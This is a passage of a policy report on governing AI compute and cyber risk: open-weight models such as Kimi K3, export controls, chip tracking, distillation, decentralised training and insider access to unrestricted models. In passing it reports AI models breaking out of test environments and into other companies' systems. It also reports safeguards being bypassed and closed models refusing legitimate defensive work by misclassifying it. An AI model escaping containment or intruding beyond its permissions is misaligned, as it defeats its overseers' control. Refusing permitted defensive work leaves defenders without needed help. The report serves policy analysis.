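The NCSC has seen attackers exploit only existing kinds of weakness in this way, and a typical attacker already had access to tools that could do the same things. AI makes these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Exploiting misconfigured systems and leaked passwords doesn't require a frontier model, so controls on the largest data centres would do little to prevent such attacks. Infrawatch, a company that monitors internet infrastructure, found the software running on 8,105 machines. That count probably includes machines used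 by legitimate testers and misses those that aren't visible from the internet.

### Restricted access and the time it buys

Developers of the most capable closed models have started to limit who can use them for cyber work. Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos because it fears misuse. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT users, but with restrictions on what it will do.

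OpenAI was cautious because, as it said in August, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own risk scale. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

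When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its models' cyber safeguards, the public version of Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got through, but a long attack takes many requests, and OpenAI also watches for patterns across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Other closed models are less secure. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways round the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can fix such weaknesses in closed models after release.

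Restricting access helps only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027. Astra was released in September 2026, so AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months for open-weight models to catch up would mean January to April 2027. It could well take longer, because open-weight models have been slowest to catch up on long attacks, at which Astra excels.

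During that time, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have equally good tools. The NCSC also advises organisations to fix known flaws within hours instead of days, disconnect systems that don't need internet access, and replace systems that can't be updated. It treats any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

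Many organisations can't move that fast. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their tactics in a week. Restrictions on closed models also affect defenders who aren't approved users, and open-weight models may be the best tools available to them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated and that companies should not publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities.

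## Foreign open-weight models and chips used abroad

The open-weight models that did best in the cyber tests came from Chinese companies, but anyone in the world can use them. A government has much less control over a file that people can download and copy than over chips crossing a border or a company that sells access to a model.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is a useful example of cross-border use because it is both open and very large. Someone in Brazil who is unknown to Moonshot could use it for fraud.

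### Training and release

Moonshot AI has not disclosed how much text it trained K3 on, according to Nvidia, so any figure for K3's training compute is a guess. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, training took 6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as the original GPT-4. Five thousand H100s would need three and a half months for that. The companies that supply the chips, the building and the power would notice such a project, and the Chinese government could too.

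The US government's influence at this stage comes from its restrictions, in place since 2022, on selling advanced chips to China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Chinese developers talk about the chip shortage "all the time". Footnotes in the model card show that Moonshot ran some of its tests on H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but not which chips it used to train K3.

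The restrictions did not stop Moonshot from developing K3, but they may have influenced how it distributed the model. The company unveiled K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had too little computing capacity to meet demand. It published the weights on 27 July. Chan argues that publishing weights lets a company short of chips use other firms' existing hardware. He thinks the chip shortage makes publication more attractive to Chinese developers but doesn't fully explain it. If he is right, chip controls slow these developers but give them a reason to release models that nobody can recall.

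Only Moonshot and the Chinese government could have stopped the release. China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly encouraged this kind of openness at a conference in Shanghai that month. British and American evaluators had already tested K3's cyber skills, but this gave them no power over a Chinese company's decision to publish it.

### How much hardware one copy needs

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of K3's file as 1.56 TB, which takes 20 H100s to hold, without any working memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 1,400 GB and fit on 18. The file is larger partly because Moonshot stored some parts of the model at higher precision, as SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* shows. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page estimated that 21 or 22 H100s would be enough in practice, so three eight-chip servers should be sufficient.

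Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed to run a model. vLLM is a popular program for running language models, and its guide *Kimi K3* lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips, or several machines if the model has to serve real traffic. Lambda, a cloud company, spread one copy of K3 over 16 chips. Another cloud company, Hyperstack, ran K3 on hardware that rented for $64 an hour, or about $1,540 a day.

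SemiAnalysis also lists Moonshot's recommendation to use 64 or more chips, which is advice about efficiency rather than a minimum. Hyperstack explains that the model runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections, which matters to a company with thousands of customers. Sixty-four H100s would cost about $2.2 million to buy, or $3,070 a day to rent at the $2 an hour per chip assumed earlier.

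K3 needs a lot of memory but not much calculation. Each token takes 2 × (1.04 × 10¹¹), or 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP, only three and a half times as much as the 30-billion-parameter example. One copy can therefore serve many people at once, and a host can divide the cost of the chips among them. Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, most of them at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A day's rent for three H100 servers, about $1,150, would buy 77 million written tokens at that price. Running a private copy makes sense only for someone who has a great deal of work for the model or strongly wants privacy.

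Anyone with a cluster or an account with a host can use K3, but it won't run on a laptop. One user on the Hugging Face page thought the best private set-up for individuals and small organisations was 16 of Nvidia's small desktop computers, for a little over $100,000. Together they would draw up to 2,500 watts, about as much as an electric kettle, and could sit in an ordinary office. Another user proposed four gaming cards and 2 TB of ordinary memory, but the first user replied that this would almost certainly be too slow to use. Nobody in the discussion reported having tried either set-up.

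Smaller models will probably catch up soon. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 scored higher than GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026. If the lag of 6 to 12 months measured for gaming cards holds, a model that scores about as well as GPT-5.5 could run at home between late 2026 and the spring of 2027. It might still be worse at long tasks, where small models' scores are least reliable.

### Three ways to use K3 from Brazil

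The Brazilian user could download the weights, buy access from a host in another country, or rent chips abroad and load the weights onto them. Different companies could notice each of these.

Downloading the 1.56 TB file takes about three and a half hours on a connection of one gigabit per second. The operator of the site that supplies it can see the download and delete the site's own copy, but can't delete anyone else's. Willison quotes a clause in Moonshot's licence that requires a company selling access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* notes that companies can still use K3 internally for free. The licence gives Moonshot some influence over large hosts that want to obey the law, but none over a fraudster with a private copy.

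Buying access is much easier, and the host may well be American. Google Cloud announced support for K3 on the day of its release, and Nvidia's *Kimi K3* offers a trial service and lists its deployment area as "Global". A host can log requests and close accounts, as the developer of a closed model can, and Moonshot can do the same for customers of its own service. But users can choose among hosts in several countries, and some hosts may not monitor requests closely.

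A company that only rents out chips sees the account but not the requests, because the customer's own software handles those.

| Step | Who could see it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot trains K3 | Its suppliers and the Chinese government | The Chinese government; the US government only by cutting off enough chips |
| Moonshot publishes the weights | Everyone | Moonshot and the Chinese government, until the release |
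| The user buys access from a host | The host, which can read the requests | The host, or the government of the host's country |
| The user rents chips abroad | The cloud provider, which sees the account and the hours | The cloud provider, or the government of its country |
| The user runs a private cluster | The download site and the chip seller, beforehand | Almost nobody after the download |

The Brazilian government has jurisdiction over the computing only if the host, the cloud provider or the cluster is in Brazil. Otherwise its police would have to start their investigation from the fraud itself.

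### What US export controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips companies may export and to whom. It has both loosened and tightened its rules for China in 2026. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. They also require the buyer to check its customers, so that banned organisations can't use the chips remotely.

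Those conditions apply to chips that go to China. For years the rules were much less clear about chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had told cloud companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among chip importers to data centres built to serve customers in China. In May 2025 BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies on rented chips could be a sign of military use, but it did not ban the practice outright (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

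The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, goes further. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these countries if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

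The details matter for anyone trying to train a model abroad:

- The limit applies to linked data centres together, and to computing sold through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- A data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it later starts serving such a customer on this scale.
- The rule also covers remote computing used to train or supply models for these companies, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.
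- Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's maximum computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. On the assumptions above, 750 H100s would need about two years to train K3, so the limit is a serious obstacle to training. It does little to restrict use, because the same 750 chips could hold about thirty copies of K3, and a company using one copy would be far below the limit.

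This part of the rule doesn't cover the Brazilian user, because Brazil is not under an arms embargo. A separate part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil and to four Asian countries where BIS thinks smuggling is a particular risk, unless the chips are going to American companies that report the shipments. This requirement could reduce the number of chips in Brazil, but it wouldn't reveal what a person was doing with 24 of them.

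The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote computing. The House of Representatives has passed the bill (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), but it is not yet law. BIS now says that its October 2023 rule already banned selling remote computing to Chinese companies. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* expresses open disbelief at this reading. The public can comment on the new rule until January, so the details could change.

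None of this covers K3's weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls work only if governments apply them at the right points. Chips and large rentals of computing power are such points because somebody has to supply them. US export rules generally don't cover published information, and requiring a licence for a file that is already on thousands of computers would have no practical effect.

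The United States briefly had a rule on the weights of advanced models, as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The November rule removed the part on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Closed models are much easier to control than open-weight models such as K3, which a government can't switch off by issuing an order to the developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam writes that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. The order shows that a government can cut off access to a closed model through its developer, but also that the result can be clumsy, since American customers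 lost access too.

### Checking where a chip is

Export rules for chips work only if the chips stay where the licence says. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check this for advanced chips sent abroad. The options include inspections, statements from the company that holds the chips, and a signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

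The signal method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the message and the reply together travelled at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in mainland China.

The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. Foster's account is weak evidence because he wants the bill to pass, but the physics is simple enough that it is plausible.

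The bill may be weaker in how much choice it leaves the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March would let the department choose among the methods. It allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, and gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, compares this unfavourably with nuclear inspections.

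By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill and two others into the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) describes the other two. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act would make allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

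Knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a customer in Shanghai or São Paulo uses it remotely. The remote-access rule is meant to fill that gap by requiring data centres to identify their customers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country would require its data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use.

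### Distillation and the claims against Chinese developers

A developer with too few chips can avoid some of the work through distillation. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Its model picks up some of the stronger model's skill without the developer needing access to the stronger model's weights.

This takes little compute. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each total 2 × 10⁹ tokens, which would cost $30,000 at K3's price for output tokens. Training a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters on them would take 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/15,000 of the estimated compute for K3's original training. 750 H100s could do this in just over an hour. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, and creating one takes a large cluster.

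American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models, but the public evidence is weak. Researchers at Graphistry, which makes software for security investigators, suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about this for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Similar performance on some tasks doesn't prove distillation, since two developers can reach the same level separately. The records of the companies that own the closed models could provide better evidence, such as unusual numbers of requests from linked accounts. Moonshot has not said how it collected K3's training data, so outsiders can't check it.

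If distillation explains much of how Chinese developers keep up, chip controls will be less effective than one would expect from the training figures. A company offering a closed model could notice distillation in its customer accounts, but a government watching data centres would see only ordinary use.

### The dispute over open weights

After the accusations, some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). The industry campaigned against the idea, and in July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News reports that the companies accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that open models also let more people find and fix weaknesses, and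 give defenders tools as good as the attackers'.

The July attack on Hugging Face gives this argument some support. Closed models refused to help the company take apart the attackers' software because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack, so it turned to open-weight models. Despite its accusation, Graphistry also called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for cybersecurity work close to the frontier standard.

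Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign. A few days later he wrote that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which other companies run open models, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but they mean that agreement among the companies is not much evidence that they are right.

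MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the campaign went too far, and he opposes a general ban on open models. But he sees no reason for the US government's new voluntary safety review to leave them out, whether Chinese or American, as it apparently does. Publishing a model's weights does not make it safer. Meta, for instance, planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to a closed model that had broken out of its test environment and altered another company's systems.

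Reviewers can test what an open model does without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The result would be useful before release, when the developer can still keep the weights private. This is the better reply to the usual objection that reviewing an open model is pointless because people can strip out its safeguards after release. MacCarthy replies that safeguards on closed models can fail too, but that answers only part of the objection, since the developer of a closed model can repair it.

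MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that people mostly get the weights from sites like Hugging Face or run the models on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law.

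K3's size helps MacCarthy's case because few people have the 20 H100s needed to run it. Banning American companies from hosting it would therefore leave most casual users with foreign hosts or weaker models. A ban would have almost no effect on the use of a model that fits on a gaming card, or on a group that can spend $100,000 on hardware. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach companies and servers in other countries, and he proposes cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons and cyber attacks. He would also make safety checks a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give Moonshot a commercial reason to have its next model checked before publishing the weights.

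## Training one model across many small sites

Distributed training means training one model on hardware at several sites, connected by long-distance links or the ordinary internet. A training run the size of Kimi K3's is hard to miss when thousands of chips are in one building. If many small sites could do the same work, a government that watches only large data centres might not learn of a new model until someone released it. People have trained models across several sites, but the largest public run used about a thousandth as much compute as a frontier training run.

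### Why training normally happens in one place

One chip would take centuries to train a large model, so developers divide the work among thousands. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the training text. After each batch, every group calculates an adjustment to each parameter. The groups then average their adjustments and apply the result, so the copies stay identical. The chips have to exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

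The list of adjustments has one entry for each of the model's parameters. For the 30-billion-parameter example, at 32 bits per parameter, it comes to 120 GB for every batch. Chips inside one machine can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and machines in the same data centre tens of gigabytes, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026). A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is less than a hundredth of a gigabyte. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at that speed, each exchange for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

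Keeping the copies identical also means one broken chip can stop all the others. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. In a data centre, staff can swap in a spare and restart from the last saved copy, but a volunteer's computer may go offline for good.

### How DiLoCo cuts the traffic

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a way to exchange updates far less often. They work at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for "distributed low-communication". The method works in rounds:

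1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for several hundred steps.
3. Each site works out how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round, and sends off those changes.
4. The system averages the changes from all the sites and uses the average to update the shared model.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the new shared model, and the next round begins.

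Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00, and four sites finish with 1.10, 1.06, 1.12 and 1.08. The average change is 0.09, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 1.09. DiLoCo also adds some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in the same direction tends to move further. In the researchers' tests, DiLoCo's method worked much better than plain averaging.

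When eight sites each trained for 500 steps per round, they communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training. The resulting model was slightly better at predicting text than one trained the ordinary way for the same time on the same amount of data. But the models in these tests had only 60 to 400 million parameters.

Adding sites makes the method less efficient, because the copies of the model drift apart in more directions between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that using eight sites instead of one loses about a third of the compute. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single-site run to produce an equally good model.

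Developers have since combined DiLoCo with heavy compression. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, using 2 bits for each change's size and 12 for its position. Sending one change in 64, at 14 bits instead of 32, shrank the data by a factor of 146. Participants recorded what they had left out and added most of it to the next round.

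### The largest public runs

Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs with published details. The table compares it with three others and with Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI has estimated. The FLOP figures for every run except Grok 4 come from the rule of thumb for training.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute in FLOP | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants with up to 112 H100s |
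| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 participants, about 17 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer chips |
| **Grok 4 (2025)** | **Not published** | **About 5 × 10²⁶** | **One company** |

Anyone was allowed to help train Covenant-72B, but few hobbyists could have, because the organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre chips newer than the H100. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain, and a program checked whether their changes improved the model.

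Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging their changes to the model, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. These figures seem inconsistent, because one participant's changes come to about 2 GB after compression, and downloading 19 other sets at that speed would take ten minutes. A limit of 500 mega*bytes* a second would roughly match the reported time, but few homes have a connection that fast.

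The finished model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2, but did somewhat worse on several other tests. Matching Llama 2 was an achievement for a group of strangers, especially since Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text. Still, the model was far weaker than the best models people could already download in March 2026.

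Pluralis-8B is closer to the popular idea of volunteers pooling their home computers. DiLoCo normally requires every site to hold the whole model, so gaming cards can't be used for large models. Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research divided the model's layers into seven stages, so that each machine held only one. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run without stopping the training. The system did 63% as much training as a comparable set of H100s in one place would have. But by the H100 figures used earlier, 19 H100s in one room could have done the same arithmetic in 40 days.

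Scattered hardware is better suited to the later stage of training, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its best answers, because most of the machines only have to run the model and send back its attempts. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines this way to turn an existing 32-billion-parameter model into INTELLECT-2. But it trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place.

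### Can volunteers catch up?

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade. It thinks the problem of slow connections can be solved, but that getting enough chips will be harder.

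Two earlier projects suggest how many chips volunteers might gather. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, reached a peak of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as training GPT-4 took. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and a training project would need a comparable way to make money from its model. Pluralis-8B, the newest run in the table, used about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute, so it is not evidence that the growth is continuing.

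### Large companies joining their own data centres

A company that links several of its own data centres is in a very different position from volunteers on home connections, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policymakers often confuse the two. They propose calling a training run "distributed" if one company coordinates it across its own sites, and "decentralised" if a community supplies the hardware and nobody is in charge.

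Large companies already train single models across multiple sites. *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, reports that Google trained Gemini across several sites and that OpenAI used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. The main reason is electricity, since a power company may be able to supply a few hundred megawatts to each of several sites but not several thousand to one site.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical group of 23 data centres next to existing American power plants, linked by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre-optic cable and drawing 10,000 megawatts in total. Together they could complete a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days. The sites would exchange updates after every batch, as in ordinary training, because the cable could carry a full set in under a quarter of a second. The cable network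 would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get enough power, because one site is simpler to build and run.

Google is also working on methods that need no special cable. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. With this method, no site waits for the others. A central program merges whatever changes have arrived, and a site that breaks down catches up later. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training.

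Google seems to be interested in reliability and in using older chips, not in hiding anything. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates a system of 2.4 million chips, each of which fails once a year on average, so one fails every 13 seconds. With all the chips running in lockstep, the system would do useful work only 40% of the time, even if it could carry on without the broken parts. Splitting the chips into 16 independent groups would raise that to 86%.

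Splitting a training run across many sites does not make a large company's run much harder to find. The smallest site in Epoch AI's example draws 300 megawatts, and the institute has trouble spotting data centres only when they draw less than 100. A government would also need to know that the sites were working together, but it could ask the company that owns them.

### Spread, shutdown and responsibility

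Kryś and colleagues worry mainly about volunteer networks, partly because these could spread advanced capabilities. At present, most people who want a powerful model without restrictions rely on a company to publish one. If those companies stopped publishing weights, a volunteer network could become another source. On the evidence so far it would be a poor substitute, but no single company could withdraw it.

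They also worry that a model could be hard to shut down. They point out that running a large open-weight model for many users still takes specialised hardware, usually in a data centre that a government can reach. A network of machines that coordinate without a central server might train or run a model without any such place to intervene. That argument applies best to models too large to run on a gaming graphics card.

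Kryś and colleagues also worry that nobody would be accountable. A law that places duties on developers needs someone to count as the developer, and it is unclear who that would be if hundreds of strangers each contributed a little computing. Pluralis designs its system so that no participant ever holds the complete model, which means an official who wanted to test it might have nobody to ask for a copy. But a model that no participant can copy is also harder to misuse in private than an ordinary open-weight one.

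These problems mostly haven't arisen yet. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, and the two newest runs don't seem to be either. A central program controls which machines may join Pluralis's network, and the company's own services save copies of the model as it trains. Covenant-72B relied on a checking program to select contributions and on a commercial storage service to distribute them. Both runs had named organisers who published papers about them. A project that needs strangers to contribute hardware has to tell them it exists, so it is easy to notice even if it is hard to stop.

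People also have good reasons to want this kind of training. Kryś and colleagues mention that it could stop a few companies from controlling all advanced AI. It could also let people train models on private data, such as car sensor readings, without handing the data to anyone.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a more general objection from the sceptic Mueller, who says AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling all networked computers. He considers that unrealistic at best. He is probably right about runs the size of Pluralis-8B, but frontier training is easier to govern for now because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*. Kryś and colleagues add that the new methods reduce communication between chips without reducing the number of chips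 a developer needs, so they expect export controls to remain useful.

### Who would bother?

Someone who wants to commit fraud or break into a network has little use for training a model across many sites, because downloading a finished one costs less and gives a better result. Even a group with the money and skill to organise a run like Covenant-72B would have spent months producing a weaker model than those already on Hugging Face.

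Frontier companies have little reason to train over the ordinary internet either, since they can afford more efficient data centres. The remaining candidates are well-funded developers who want to build a powerful new model but face strict rules against it. Few such rules exist today, so few developers have this motive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that scattered training could weaken rules based on compute thresholds, but that registering chips and protecting whistleblowers would restore much of the rules' effectiveness.

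Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. He lists distributed training among several things that could remove that option. Another is the steady fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, which may well matter more over a few years. Epoch AI estimates that this compute falls sixfold each year. At that rate, by about the middle of 2029 a developer could match Grok 4 with the compute used to train Covenant-72B. A thousand H100s in one building could supply that much in two weeks, so the developer would have little need to spread them across sites.

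## Insiders who use compute that someone else has paid for

An employee of a large AI company already has access to some of the biggest data centres in the world, which the company pays for, whereas volunteers who train a model together have to supply their own chips. Misuse by such an employee may depend on hardware worth billions of dollars and still cost the employee nothing, so it has no fixed place on a scale from home computers to data centres.

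*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes the US definition of insider risk, in which an insider is someone who has authorised access and uses it, knowingly or not, to do harm. This can be a junior engineer, a contractor, a chief executive or somebody who got the job under a false name.

### Employees with unreleased or unrestricted models

AI companies use their newest models before anyone else can, and never release some of them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it calls Model 2 and said it had no current plans to release it externally (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to the commentator thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also said it was less confident in its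 assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

Some employees can also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public model's safeguards. Evaluators often work with these because they learn little about whether a model can do a task if it refuses. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious insider could use such access to launch a massive cyber attack or pass the model to a foreign government. Companies run their strongest models this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the Claude models that broke into real computer systems during tests were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards.

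An employee's attack would use a tiny share of the company's computing capacity. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, about as many as Kimi K3, and the employee uses 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for one run on its simulated network. At two FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in about 14 hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so the attack would use about one part in 170,000 of a day's capacity. Even if real use were ten times less efficient, the attack would be too small to notice in the power bill.

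Privileged access also extends beyond a company's own staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The 133 million chats include every harmless one, so the figure doesn't measure misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised users had reached its Mythos model through a supplier's systems, days after it had restricted the model to a small group of companies. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had so far found no breach of its own systems.

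None of these reports describes an employee who used an unrestricted model to attack somebody. Such cases should be rare, because AI companies have thousands of employees, whose names they know, compared with hundreds of millions of mostly anonymous users. But an employee with a helpful-only version of a model doesn't have to get past safeguards first, as a member of the public does.

### Stolen weights

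An employee who misuses a model at work needs the company's computers every time. A thief who copies the weights needs them once.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, explains the attraction. The weights are the product of everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and compute, and the thief gets the product without the spending. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking them. The report also defined five security levels, according to the kind of attacker a company could keep out:

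| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a limited effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The same states, when this target is their top priority |

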